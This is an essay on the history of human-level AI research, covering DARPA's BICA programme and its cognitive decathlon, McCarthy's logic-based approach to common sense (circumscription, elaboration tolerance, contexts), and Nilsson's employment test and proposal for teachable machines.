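Several teams started from the anatomy of the brain. Randall O'Reilly of the University of Colorado had spent 15 years modelling three regions. In an interview for Neurology Reviews' *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience*, he said that his model of the posterior cortex could recognise 100 everyday objects despite changes in size and rotation. His model of the hippocampus could remember particular events. His model of the prefrontal cortex could do the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which the player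 has to notice unannounced changes in the sorting rule. He planned to join the three models into one agent. Mark Gluck of Rutgers also worked on the hippocampus. At MIT, *CHIP* (Shrobe, Tennenbaum and colleagues, 2006) matched layers of processing to areas of the cortex, with reflection in the high-level association cortex and reactions in the sensorimotor and limbic areas.

Other teams started from psychology. John Laird of the University of Michigan, who had developed Soar with Newell, wanted to study how emotions shape decisions. A group at George Mason University made the idea of a self central, and wrote on its page for the Krasnow Institute's *BICA Project* that nobody could reach human-level cognition without one.

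One of the designs produced in this phase came from George Mason. *An Integrated Self-Aware Cognitive Architecture* (DeJong, Samsonovich and Ascoli, 2008), the team's final report, describes three building blocks. The first is the schema, a small network that represents a concept and refers to other schemas. For example, the schema for a face of a cube refers to four edges and four corners, and another schema represents the rule that a driver yields to a car on the right. The second is the mental state, a set of active schemas that belong to one point of view, such as "I-Now" or "I-Next". When a mental state is no longer active, the system stores it as a memory of an event. The third is the cognitive map, which places related ideas near each other so that the system can find its memories.

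They give an example of how a robot might learn a new concept from instructions. Somebody tells it to turn towards a pillar, memorise the distance, and turn slowly to the right until the pillar is no longer straight ahead. The robot then has to find the spot straight ahead at the memorised distance, which is "to the right of the pillar". It stores the procedure as a schema that it can apply to other objects.

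The team called the result robust and "capable of significant cognitive growth", but this was a forecast. They had written a specification and a prototype of the core components, and left lower-level sensing and movement to a larger system planned for the second phase.

### The cognitive decathlon

DARPA also needed a way to compare the finished systems with people, and a group that included the psychologist Shane Mueller designed one. Mueller's *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant* (2008) starts from Alan Turing's proposal to call a machine intelligent if a person could not tell its conversation from a human's. Mueller thought that hardly any serious researcher was trying to pass that test. He pointed out that it involves three separate choices: which abilities to test, how closely the machine must resemble its target, and who the target is. Varying these choices can make the test much easier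 without making it trivial.

The designers chose a typical two-year-old as the target. Children of that age can walk, build towers, use tools to solve simple problems, and speak in sentences of two or three words. At first an agent would have to perform as well as a two-year-old. Later its behaviour would also have to follow the broad patterns of human behaviour, including typical mistakes. The agent would act through a robot or a simulated body, and a single system had to perform all the tasks.

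The tests came in three sets. The challenge scenarios were complex tasks, intended to be too hard for collections of special-purpose programs. The biovalidity assessments would check how closely the agent's workings resembled those of a brain. The "cognitive decathlon" tested basic skills through roughly 20 tasks in six groups.

| Group | One of its tasks | What the designers looked for |
|---|---|---|
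| Vision | Decide whether two objects are the same when one of them has turned | Correct answers, which need physical or mental rotation |
| Search and navigation | Visit every target light in a room | Routes close to the shortest, in a time proportional to the number of lights |
| Manual control | Watch a device complete a task without seeing the operator's controls, then achieve the same goal | Success by a similar method |
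| Knowledge | Remember whether a particular arrangement of objects appeared in this room | Better memory for objects studied longer |
| Language | Learn a verb such as "chase" from examples | Understanding who is chasing whom |
| Simple movement | Reach for targets of different sizes and distances | The same relation between difficulty and time as in people |

Intention mimicry, the manual task in the table, comes closest to common sense. The agent never sees the operator's movements, so it cannot copy them and has to work out what the operator was trying to do.

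Other tasks fit the plan less well, such as finding a short route through many points, a standard problem in computer science. Mueller argued that people solve it with their visual system, since their routes are only about 5 per cent longer than the best. But ordinary programs can also find good routes quickly without checking every possibility, so a good route would not have shown that an agent worked as people do. The problem also has no obvious connection to two-year-olds. In *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon*, Simpson and Twardy objected to the decathlon's coverage, comparing it with a standard psychological model that divides human intelligence into factors and proposing extra tests to fill the gaps.

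### Why BICA stopped

DARPA ended BICA after the design phase, so no agent ever took the decathlon. The Star-Ledger, a New Jersey newspaper, broke the news in March 2007. Its article, *A quiet death for bold project to map the mind* (Coughlin, 2007), reported that the first phase had cost about $9.5 million and that the second would have cost $50 million to $100 million over five years. Gunning confirmed the decision by email. Participants had been hearing rumours for months but had not been officially told, and DARPA's website was still inviting proposals. The news spread slowly, and five months later a trade reporter was still suggesting in Route Fifty's *No robot left behind* (2007) that BICA might grow into a public contest between brainlike systems.

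DARPA's spokeswoman cited "changing priorities" as the reason and said the agency reviewed its programmes every 18 months, considering resources and technical progress. Some observers thought DARPA was moving from basic research to projects that could help troops in Iraq and Afghanistan sooner. An analyst at the American Association for the Advancement of Science told Coughlin that he had seen no convincing data for this.

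The cut by Congress probably contributed to DARPA's decision not to fund BICA's second phase, since both came in the same fiscal year, but it cannot be the whole explanation. BICA belonged to a budget line for research on learning, which grew from $22.3 million in 2006 to $33.1 million in 2007 and $36.6 million in 2008 in the Department of Defense's February 2007 figures. The second phase would have needed $10 million to $20 million a year, which DARPA could have paid for by giving up something else.

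O'Reilly offered another explanation, that progress would have been hard to measure. He asked how anyone could test whether software was adapting to new situations, and mentioned training it on one video game and then grading it on another. The decathlon addressed this problem, but it was awkward for a sponsor because even complete success would have given DARPA a system with the abilities of a toddler, after five years and perhaps $100 million.

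### Three programmes on learning

The learning research that survived had closer links to military work. The transfer learning programme aimed to build systems that could use what they had learned in one situation to act well in another on first meeting it. DARPA's budget papers justified this on the grounds that military operations seldom repeat themselves. By early 2007 researchers had shown that an agent could learn enough about a subject to perform an unfamiliar task within it. They still planned to take the harder step of combining knowledge from several subjects to solve a problem in a new one.

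The integrated learning programme tried to teach computers complicated procedures by having them watch experts at their ordinary work. Most machine learning needs many carefully prepared examples, but these systems would see only a few and have to fill the gaps by reasoning. A system that watched officers plan air operations, for instance, would work out a general method by combining what it saw with knowledge about aircraft and how to keep them apart. This approach was close to the St. Thomas participants' view that no single technique would be enough, though DARPA applied it to air operations and medical logistics rather than to children with blocks.

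Bootstrapped learning copied the way schools teach, with each level of concepts helping students understand the next. DARPA wanted a computer to learn in the same way from manuals, worked examples, simulators and expert demonstrations. Minsky's baby machines had stalled after a promising start, and a planned curriculum was a reasonable way to try to avoid that. The programme had an unusually good test of generality. Its designers put a standard interface between the learning system and the lessons, so that nobody could build knowledge of the subject into the learner, and planned to teach a single system to perform in three quite different domains.

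### Human-level AI or military assistants?

People in these programmes disagreed about the programmes' purpose. O'Reilly said that BICA's long-term goal was "to finally solve the artificial intelligence problem", after which machines could do virtually anything that people do. Gunning, who managed the programme, told the same magazine that the goal was to imitate human processing in order to do specific applications better, not to create general computer systems that think like humans. The systems would be able to carry knowledge from one situation to a similar one, but "would in no way have the broad, general knowledge" of a person. As a manager, Gunning had reasons to promise less than a scientist might hope for, but he was describing what DARPA was prepared to fund.

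PAL's budget line received $49.5 million in fiscal year 2006 alone, about five times the cost of BICA's whole first phase. DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, defended cognitive research to Congress that year by describing computers that would speed up commanders' decisions. The Pentagon also hoped that automating support work would free more people for combat.

The official language also became more modest. In the 2005 budget paper, officials promised machines that would "literally be systems that know what they are doing". In 2007 they repeated the promise without the word "literally". The opening description of the Department of Defense's *Cognitive Computing Systems* (2008) said only that the ability to reason, learn and adapt would raise computing to new levels.

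Even so, the assistants went beyond narrow AI for the military. PAL's yearly tests rewarded learning, and an assistant that understands its user's work needs many of the abilities that Minsky and Nilsson thought the field had neglected. IPTO was also one of the few sponsors willing to fund combining other people's systems, work that Davies said colleagues looked down on. DARPA also gave a grant to AI@50. McCarthy, who disliked research planned by committees, could fairly have objected that the office decided in advance which abilities mattered and expected results every year. BICA was the only one of these programmes with a test modelled on the whole range of a person's abilities, in this case a very young child's, and DARPA ended it before the test could be taken.

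The researchers kept the name and the larger ambition. In *Toward a Growing Computational Replica of the Human Mind*, the preface to a 2008 AAAI symposium, Samsonovich and Mueller proposed building a system with just enough ability to keep learning by itself, choosing its own goals, until it reached the human level. Mueller (2010) adapted many of the decathlon's tasks for PEBL, a programming language for psychology experiments.

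## McCarthy's case for basic research and logic, 2004–2007

In *The Future of AI: A Manifesto* (2005), John McCarthy, by then an emeritus professor at Stanford, argued that human-level AI is the field's long-term goal and that people should judge basic research by whether it brings that goal closer. He noted that programs still could not play go at master level or learn science from the Internet. DARPA, by contrast, set its cognitive systems programmes goals that a team could demonstrate every year. McCarthy also had warnings for DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public sponsors of AI research in the United States.

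Go was a telling choice because a computer had already beaten the world chess champion. In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) attributed the weakness of go programs to their inability to divide the board into regions, study each separately, and then work out how they affect one another where that matters. Researchers had hardly started on this problem. The Internet example concerned common sense. In the abstract of a lecture, *The Logical Road to Human Level AI* (2005), McCarthy wrote that no program could learn any branch of science from textbooks on the Web, and that most AI research used formal languages too weak to express many things young children know. Programs have since succeeded at both go and learning from the Web, largely with the bigger neural networks that he doubted would be enough.

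In a footnote to *Elaboration Tolerance* (2003), McCarthy complained of a recent fad among sponsors for demanding that all research promise practical results within three years. He thought researchers were not getting those results and were learning much less than they would from small, well-chosen problems. He called such a problem a "Drosophila", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it breeds quickly and a thousand fit in a bottle.

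In *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, McCarthy (2006) wrote that he was dissatisfied with most AI researchers' lack of ambition, though he also saw more interest in human-level AI than at any time in the previous 40 years. He thought the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas. He did not think that computers a thousand times faster, more axioms of the kind Cyc already had, or bigger neural nets would be enough. Because nobody can predict when such ideas will come, he said that human-level AI might take five years or five hundred.

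### Who decides what is relevant

McCarthy made his fullest argument about human-level AI in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, a 1996 talk that he published in revised form in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2007. In it, he contrasts two "informatic situations", his term for the kinds of information and reasoning available to a person or program.

In a bounded informatic situation, somebody has decided in advance which phenomena to consider. An astronomer calculating a comet's path with Newton's theory leaves out the gas escaping from the comet and the electromagnetic force of the solar wind. If those turn out to matter, a person has to develop a new theory. Using probabilities does not remove this limit, because somebody still has to fix the list of possibilities. Almost all AI programs worked this way. The usual blocks-world program could state that one block was on another but not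 that it was partly on another, and MYCIN was limited in the same way.

In the common sense informatic situation, there is no preset limit on which facts may become relevant. The known facts are incomplete, many concepts have no exact definition, and nobody can fully predict the effects of an action. McCarthy illustrates how quickly the relevant facts can change with a woman buying dinner at a butcher's counter. She remembers that her son, who is flying in that afternoon, likes steak, and decides to check whether his plane is on time. She now needs to know how to get flight information, which has nothing to do with shopping for dinner.

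McCarthy's other example is an exam question that asks students to find the height of a building with a barometer. The examiner wants them to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, lower it on a string and measure the string, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the height. Grading these answers requires some physics as well as knowledge of roofs, string and janitors, and no one could list in advance everything a grader might need to know.

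For McCarthy, reaching human-level AI means making systems that succeed in this common sense situation. This is why he strongly objected to colleagues who redefined AI around the tasks that programs could already do. A program that reasons from relevant facts chosen by a person may be very useful, but the person is still doing work that human-level AI would have to do. Research that always starts with the facts already chosen cannot discover how to choose them. He thought redefining AI this way was especially harmful to students. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), an article for laymen, he defined AI as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines.

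People narrow a problem before solving it, as bounded programs do, but McCarthy argued that a person can tell when the narrow version no longer fits and can replace it, whereas a program depended on its programmer to do this. He did not think bounded programs were a waste of time, and his argument does not show that they are.

### Jumping to conclusions in logic

McCarthy saw two main routes to human-level AI. One was to imitate the brain, and the other was to study the problems faced by anything trying to achieve goals in the world. He expected both to succeed eventually and saw them as competing in a race. He took the second and used mathematical logic, which he called the most awkward approach "except for all the others that have been tried".

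Logic seemed able to supply the reusable facts that MYCIN's rules lacked, but ordinary logic ruled out nonmonotonic reasoning. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, McCarthy argues that no choice of axioms can fix this. A model of some premises is a possible state of affairs in which they are all true. In 1929 Kurt Gödel proved that ordinary first-order logic can already derive every sentence that is true in all models of its premises. Any extension that derives more must therefore sometimes derive a sentence that is false in some of those models, so the program has to risk being wrong.

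McCarthy took this risk with circumscription, which he first proposed in 1977. The program assumes that nothing has a given property except the things it can show to have it. The property is usually abnormality, written Ab. McCarthy illustrated circumscription with birds in his 2004 slides. In the sentences below, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and each sentence holds for every x.

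| | Sentence | In English |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬Ab(Aspect1(x)) → ¬flies(x) | Normally, things do not fly |
| 2 | bird(x) → Ab(Aspect1(x)) | Birds are abnormal in that respect |
| 3 | bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab(Aspect2(x)) → flies(x) | Normally, birds fly |
| 4 | penguin(x) → Ab(Aspect2(x)) | Penguins are abnormal birds in that respect |
| 5 | penguin(x) ∧ ¬Ab(Aspect3(x)) → ¬flies(x) | Normally, penguins do not fly |

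The aspects keep different kinds of abnormality apart, so that a bird can be unusual in one way and ordinary in another.

Suppose that a program has only sentences 1 to 3 and the fact that Tweety is a bird. Sentence 2 forces every bird to be abnormal in the first aspect, but nothing forces any bird to be abnormal in the second. The program therefore assumes that none is, applies sentence 3, and concludes that Tweety flies. Then somebody adds sentences 4 and 5 and the fact that Tweety is a penguin. Sentence 4 now makes Tweety abnormal in the second aspect, so sentence 3 yields nothing about him. Nothing makes him abnormal in the third, so sentence 5 applies and he does not fly. Nobody has deleted or edited a sentence. The enlarged set gives the general result

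flies(x) ≡ bird(x) ∧ ¬penguin(x)

which means that the things that fly are exactly the birds that are not penguins.

The formal definition makes "the only things" precise. Let A(p, f) mean that all the sentences come out true when p is the set of abnormal things and f is the set of things that fly, while the birds and the penguins stay the same. Circumscription requires A(Ab, flies) and adds the condition

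¬∃p ∃f [A(p, f) ∧ p < Ab]

where ¬∃ means "there is no" and p < Ab means that Ab contains everything in p and something more. So the sentences must be true, and no other way of making them true may have a strictly smaller set of abnormal things.

Because the set of penguins stays fixed, the result does not settle whether a bird of unknown species flies. The program would have to assume separately that the bird is not a penguin, as people do without noticing. McCarthy thought people sometimes make such assumptions by relying on a convention of conversation, since a speaker who meant a penguin would have said so. Sometimes they rely on a convention of record-keeping, as when a traveller assumes that flights missing from the timetable do not exist. He also thought people ignore some dangers, such as lightning, because they are so improbable.

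McCarthy knew this kind of reasoning can fail badly. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the earth from the rate at which it was losing heat, and eventually put it at 20 to 40 million years. His arithmetic was correct, but he assumed he knew of every source of heat, and nobody had yet discovered radioactivity.

Reasoning about time caused a more technical failure. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale described a case in which somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. The common-sense conclusion is that the victim dies. But a story in which the gun becomes unloaded for no apparent reason during the wait, and the victim survives, is equally acceptable to a program that only minimises abnormality, because each story contains one abnormal event. McCarthy had hoped that a simple theory of abnormality would be enough for reasoning about actions, but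 conceded that it had not worked when he tried it. Other researchers found repairs, but some of these required the axioms to be written in unintuitive ways or ruled out premises about the future.

### Adding oars to a puzzle

McCarthy wanted to be able to add facts to the description of a problem without starting again, a property he named elaboration tolerance. He studied it with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals will eat the missionaries. The computer scientist Saul Amarel had reduced each state of the puzzle to three numbers, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle starts at 331 and ends at 000. Because there are only 32 combinations, a student can easily write a program that finds the eleven-crossing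 solution.

One variation of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle puts an oar on each bank. One person can row with one oar, but two people need two. Any reader can see that a cannibal should cross alone, fetch the other oar, and return, which leaves the original puzzle. Amarel's three numbers don't record where the oars are, so a programmer would have to redesign the states.

McCarthy wrote the puzzle in the situation calculus, a logical notation that he had introduced in the 1960s. A situation s is a snapshot of the world, and Result(a, s) is the situation after somebody does a. His main rule about crossing, for the bank that a group leaves, is

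¬Ab(Aspect1(group, b1, b2, s)) → Value(Inhabitants(b1), Result(Cross(group, b1, b2), s)) = Value(Inhabitants(b1), s) \ group

where "\" means "without". Unless something is abnormal about the crossing, the people on bank b1 afterwards are those who were there before, without the group that crossed. Another rule adds the group to the opposite bank. To bring in the oars, he adds one sentence. If O(s) stands for the number of oars in the boat, it comes to

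Card(group) > O(s) → Ab(Aspect1(group, b1, b2, s))

If the group has more people than the boat has oars, the crossing is abnormal, and the main rule no longer implies that it will work. The program also needs facts about where the oars are and an action for putting them in the boat, but these are additions too. A shortage of oars is an exception to the crossing rule, as the penguin was to sentence 3. People generally treat plans this way. McCarthy observed that a travel agent does not tell a customer to wear clothes on the plane, because customers fill in the obvious conditions.

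McCarthy could not make other changes just by adding sentences. Adding that there are four missionaries and four cannibals contradicts the sentence that there are three, so someone has to edit the axioms to replace the 3, which he called "minor brain surgery". Making the boat hold three instead of two raises the same problem, because the sentence limiting a group to fewer than three still applies. In another version, one missionary is Jesus, who can walk on water. McCarthy proposed adding that if any group can cross, the same group with Jesus can cross too. He admitted that this looked like a cheat, since it does not mention walking on water. It also clashes with the boat's limit of two, because together they imply that no pair without Jesus can cross.

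People make mistakes with such changes too. McCarthy wrote that four missionaries and four cannibals could cross in a boat that holds three, but that five of each could not. Joohyung Lee then showed him that five of each could.

By 2006 Vladimir Lifschitz, a logician at the University of Texas, had handled 9 of McCarthy's 19 variations on a children's puzzle with a program called the Causal Calculator. This was real progress on a problem that is harder than it sounds. But it was a modest result for a single puzzle, and a person had to translate each variation from English into logic first.

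### Mount Everest, two Holmeses and a spare-parts kit

Much everyday knowledge concerns things without clear boundaries. Nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to Mount Everest, yet it is definitely true that Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay climbed it in 1953, and that McCarthy never set foot on it. He thought it a waste of time to define such approximate concepts exactly. The welfare of a chicken was his other example. It is unclear whether a chicken is better off pampered and eventually slaughtered or free among the foxes, but wringing its neck certainly harms it. In symbols,

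Welfare(x, Result(Kill(x), s)) < Welfare(x, s)

A program can use this sentence even though the value on the right is often undefined.

Some concepts become exact once the setting is clear. In the Sherlock Holmes stories Holmes is a detective, and his mother's maiden name has no answer. In American legal history Holmes is a judge, and his mother's maiden name was Jackson. McCarthy wanted logic to treat a context as an object that a program can name and discuss, and wrote Ist(c, p) for "p is true in context c". His practical example is a jet engine that General Electric sells to the US Air Force. The Air Force's price includes a kit of spare parts, while General Electric lists the kit separately. A program that merged the two databases would find two prices for one engine. With contexts, it could store a rule that links them:

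Value(AF, Price(engine)) = Value(GE, Price(engine)) + Value(GE, Price(Spare-Parts-Kit(engine)))

Contexts also gave McCarthy a use for narrow theories. Real blocks are not perfect cubes and do not line up, but a robot could enter the simple blocks-world context, plan a tower there, and then use the plan outside that context. This fills a gap in Nilsson's idea of a general program that uses specialised ones as tools, because the general program can reason about when a tool's assumptions hold. McCarthy added that there should be no outermost context, because the program must always be able to step outside its current context and treat it as an object.

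Stepping outside also allows introspection. By age five, a child who finds crayons in a sweet box can remember having thought it held sweets. Deep Blue could not even express the thought that it was a chess program and examined far more irrelevant moves than a human does. McCarthy thought a program would need such knowledge of itself, at least to judge how well it was using its thinking time.

McCarthy had least to show on heuristics, the rules of thumb that tell a reasoner what to try first. He considered them the largest qualitative gap between people and computers, though the computer's speed often hides it. General theorem-proving programs were very slow, and the fast ones were highly specialised. He wanted a general reasoner that could take advice about a subject and then run at perhaps a twentieth of the speed of a special-purpose program. He had described something similar in 1959,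 but nearly 40 years later neither he nor anyone else had made a start on it. In 2006 he wrote that he still had no specific proposals.

McCarthy said that these requirements would apply to any approach, including neural nets. They therefore matter more than the logical formalisms he designed to meet them. A network that learns from text also has to handle exceptions, such as penguins among birds that fly, unstated conditions, such as a boat having its oars, and names, such as Holmes, that refer to different people in different contexts.

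### One in twenty

At the AAAI Fellows' Symposium on 16 July 2006, McCarthy proposed that an agency fund individual fellowships for young researchers and students to find the new ideas. According to the notes by Chao and Aggarwal, he expected one in twenty to make a breakthrough. He argued that human-level AI was more likely to come from individuals doing basic research than from programmes that committees recommend, and said that no committee had suggested the subject of any of his own work. He had made similar proposals since the 1980s. In the 2004 slides he described the person he had in mind as young, smart, knowledgeable and "independent of the fashions in AI".

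The figure was a guess, but if each fellow had a 5 per cent chance of a breakthrough, twenty fellowships would have about a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one. It would take about sixty to reach 95 per cent. Almost all the fellows would fail, which is hard to defend to a legislature that wants annual results, but sixty fellows would still cost far less than PAL.

McCarthy's own experience of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop partly supported his case. The Rockefeller Foundation gave only half the money the organisers asked for, but he thought the planned collective work did not happen mainly because the participants had their own research agendas and largely kept to them. The stars were Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who came for a few days and presented a theorem-proving program they had already developed.

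One objection to McCarthy's fellowships is that intelligence may need many parts that no single fellow can build. In the symposium discussion, one participant argued that AI had failed to create the shared infrastructure its research needed. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, suggested a large common knowledge base so that newcomers could move faster. McCarthy replied that this might be a fundamental mistake. The fellowships were a cheap way to look for a missing concept, if that was what held the field back, but a lone fellow could do little about the labour of combining parts or a shortage of data and computing power.

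### Doubts among the logicians

McCarthy's colleagues, including some who worked on logic, accepted less of his programme than he hoped. At the same symposium, he led a small group on how logic must change to represent common sense. The other members were Lifschitz; Donald Loveland, known for work on automatic theorem proving; and Leslie Valiant, a theorist of computation and learning. According to Chao and Aggarwal's record of his report, the group agreed on nonmonotonic reasoning but questioned the rest.

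The group suggested that weak axioms might be enough to handle approximate concepts. In ordinary logic, one can write that killing a chicken reduces welfare without defining welfare, and leave the other questions open. McCarthy conceded in an afterthought that this seemed right for the form of the sentences, though their meaning still seemed mysterious to him. This is a large concession, because it removes much of the need for a new logic, even though it leaves a puzzle for philosophers. The group also questioned whether contexts had to be objects. McCarthy had already remarked in the 2004 slides that this idea "hasn't been popular. Too bad."

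A bigger doubt concerned the labour of writing all these sentences. McCarthy himself quoted a 2005 paper in which Lenat and his colleagues admitted that Cyc, the largest attempt, had not yet fulfilled its original promise to give a program enough knowledge to learn from language as people do. Lenat thought the program lacked common sense knowledge rather than the ability to parse English, and McCarthy agreed. But McCarthy did not expect more axioms of the same kind to help. He wanted to develop better languages first and test them on small problems. He had published his first paper on the approach in 1959, and nobody could say how long this stage would last.

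Ben Kuipers, whose group at the symposium discussed how a robot could learn common sense from its own experience, rejected writing it in by hand. He said that basic categories such as space, time, actions and objects must come from a learning process, either evolution or the individual's own experience, and that the genetic code is too small to specify all the knowledge that even the visual cortex needs. McCarthy, by contrast, thought that babies and dogs are born knowing that objects persist, because they look for objects that have gone out of sight. He saw no reason to make a robot relearn knowledge that had taken so long to evolve. But programmers can only build in knowledge that somebody has stated, and in 2004 McCarthy still listed as an open question what is built into newborn babies that nobody had managed to build into a program.

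## Nilsson's employment test and teachable machines, 2005–2008

McCarthy's question about what newborn babies already know also mattered to Nilsson, because he wanted to build a machine with some inborn abilities and teach it the rest. He argued for this approach in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, an article in the Winter 2005 issue of AAAI's *AI Magazine*. In it, he also proposed measuring the field's progress against the work people are paid to do.

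*Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (Nilsson, 1984) described a new class of machines that could do work requiring reasoning, judgment and perception, and discussed whether they would put people out of work. Twenty years later, Nilsson used the prospect of machines doing people's jobs as a test for human-level AI.

### One program per job, or one learner

Nilsson's first premise was that a machine with human-level intelligence could do most of the tasks that people do for pay. He expected some colleagues, even those who wanted human-level AI, to protest that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. The Foresight Institute quotes his reply, which was to ask what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those things. This is hard to fault as a point about the meaning of the words. Human-level AI would make it possible to automate the jobs, but it does not follow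 that a field that had automated them would have human-level AI.

His second premise was that writing a special-purpose program for each job is the wrong way to get there. His clearest reason comes from a challenge he set in 1996 and quoted in his 2010 history. He wanted a robot to run errands in an ordinary office building that had not been adapted for robots. It would have to do any task that a person might reasonably expect of it, given its sensors and limbs, and work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. He did not think the builders could anticipate every task, so the robot would have to plan and learn some of them. Most jobs also include tasks that are hard to anticipate, such as the things a receptionist does that no job description mentions.

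Some simple algebra shows when a teachable system would also be cheaper. Suppose that a special-purpose program costs c for each job, while a teachable system costs G to build and then t to teach each job. For n jobs the bills are nc and G + nt, so the teachable system is cheaper when

n > G / (c − t)

If building the teachable system costs as much as 300 special-purpose programs, and teaching it a job costs a tenth as much as writing a program, it becomes cheaper at 334 jobs. These figures are invented, and nobody in 2005 knew how to build such a system. But the formula shows why a hospital or an airline with one job to automate had no reason to pay for the system.

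Nilsson concluded that researchers should build general-purpose systems that people could educate to do any of the thousands of jobs that humans do. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, adopted this as the goal for their own research community. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, a Stanford lecture on 15 April 2008, Nilsson (2008) quoted Turing's remark that a universal machine saves engineers from building a different machine for every job, because they only have to write a different program. A teachable machine would extend this idea by removing the need to write a program for each job.

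### The employment test

Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test with what he called the employment test. To pass it, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The measure of progress is a fraction:

score = jobs that machines can do acceptably ÷ all the jobs on the list

Nilsson's test counts a job if machines can do it, whether or not any employer uses them. According to *What is AGI?* (2013), an explainer from MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, Nilsson chose this criterion partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did.

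In the 2008 lecture, Nilsson showed the same 22 jobs that he had printed in 2005, a sample from an online list of more than 1,500. If the jobs count equally, each is worth about 4.5 per cent. Nilsson did not say how many people work in each job, so the numbers below are for an imaginary town where 1,000 people do these jobs.

| Job | Workers in each job (invented) |
|---|---|
| Retail salesperson | 300 |
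| Maid and housekeeping cleaner; home health aide; hand packer and packager | 100 |
| Receptionist; security guard | 80 |
| Dishwasher; farm, greenhouse or nursery worker | 50 |
| Computer programmer; financial examiner; geographer; library assistant; lodging manager; machine assembler; marriage and family counsellor; meeting planner; paralegal; proofreader; roofer's helper; sales engineer; small engine repairer; tour guide | 10 |

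One hypothetical machine is a program without a body that can plan meetings, examine accounts, write software, prepare legal papers, proofread and do geography. Another is a robot that can clean rooms, wash dishes and pack boxes.

| | Jobs counted equally | Jobs weighted by workers |
|---|---|---|
| Desk program | 6 of 22, or 27% | 60 of 1,000, or 6% |
| Robot | 3 of 22, or 14% | 250 of 1,000, or 25% |

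The desk program scores twice as high as the robot on one count and about a quarter as high on the other. Counting each job equally is the plain reading of Nilsson's words. It also suits his purpose better, because three hundred salespeople doing the same job don't widen the range of abilities a machine needs, though their number matters a great deal for forecasting unemployment.

But equal counting depends on how the list divides up work. If the list splits cleaning into hotels, offices and private homes, and the robot can do all three, it does 5 jobs out of 24 and its score rises from 14 to 21 per cent, though it can do no more than before. The weighted score stays at 25 per cent, because the same 100 cleaners are spread over three entries. The sample of 22 jobs is also small. Even if Nilsson drew them at random, a program that did six of them might, by the usual statistical margin, be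 able to do anywhere from about 13 to 48 per cent of the full list.

Nilsson's definition also leaves open who decides whether a program does a job "acceptably". A program that does nine-tenths of a paralegal's work but misses filing deadlines gets no credit for that job. MIRI suggested writing a vocational exam for each job, like the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence.

Someone who can do only one of the 22 jobs scores under 5 per cent on this test, so the test sets the standard of a whole workforce. MIRI doubted that any single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs, but thought that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each. People can learn new jobs, and Nilsson wanted to build machines with that ability.

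### What the machine would start with

Nilsson wanted to begin with a system whose built-in abilities were "minimal, although extensive". The builders would include only the abilities it needed in order to be taught, but there are many of these. For example, an apprentice told to clear the tables by the window must already be able to recognise tables, understand the sentence, and guess that a half-eaten meal should stay where it is. Nilsson insisted that the system be able, from the start, to improve through learning.

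Nilsson placed this plan in a line of earlier proposals. In 1950 Turing had suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it. He supposed that a child's mind contains rather little mechanism and so would be easy to program. In the 2008 lecture Nilsson added two more recent ideas. One was the "cognitive substrate" of Nicholas Cassimatis, a researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. This is a fairly small set of abilities for reasoning about things such as time, space and cause, which Cassimatis thought could support all the others. The other was Lenat's plan for Cyc to learn by reading once it knew enough. The three proposals differ in how much to build in, with Turing's building in the least and Lenat's the most, and this was the most important thing to get right. Baby machines, which started with little built in, and Cyc, which started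 with a great deal, had both already stalled.

Nilsson found the teaching method in Minsky's early work. In 1961 Minsky had written that a learning system needs a graded series of problems. It should be able to solve the first with the abilities it starts with, and each later one with simple combinations of methods it has already developed. The only alternatives he saw were to supply advanced abilities from the beginning or to imitate evolution's enormous search. In his 2010 history Nilsson judged that Minsky was exactly right, because the field had tried both alternatives and got useful tools but not human-level AI. This is a fair reason to try the graded series, but little evidence that it will work.

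By then Nilsson also had a more specific idea of the abilities a machine would need before its education could begin. He took them from a list that Brooks published in 2008: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old, and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought a system with all four could be educated the way people are, but that achieving them would be very hard.

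### Why so few people tried

Near the end of the 2008 lecture, Nilsson listed 22 technical tools that AI had produced, including neural networks, satisfiability solvers and statistical grammars. He also listed about eight fields that were using them, such as genomics, aeronautics and business. He then wrote that little work was being done toward human-level AI and asked why.

Nilsson gives one answer in *Routes to the Summit*, the abstract of another talk from the same period, which compares the field to an expedition up an unclimbed mountain. Some climbers gave up the summit early, saying it was nobler to use their gear to help people along the way. Later the gear became so good that even more went off into "green valleys" to work on problems in biology, business and defence. Nilsson's explanation is kinder than Minsky's, who blamed fashion and a wish to please investors, and it fits the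 cost formula better. Each of these researchers could do something useful right away for one sponsor, while the benefit of a teachable machine would be spread over hundreds of jobs that nobody had yet paid for.

According to Nilsson, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida rejected human-level AI as a goal. They argued that programs already beat people at many things, so the human level was in some ways too modest, and that there was no shortage of humans to do human thinking. Nilsson replied that people cost money to employ, however many there are, and that scientists would go on building models of the brain's functions to understand them. His economic argument is strong as a prediction of what people will pay for, but less comforting as a recommendation. Nilsson accepted that those who lost their jobs would need a share of the wealth the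 machines created.

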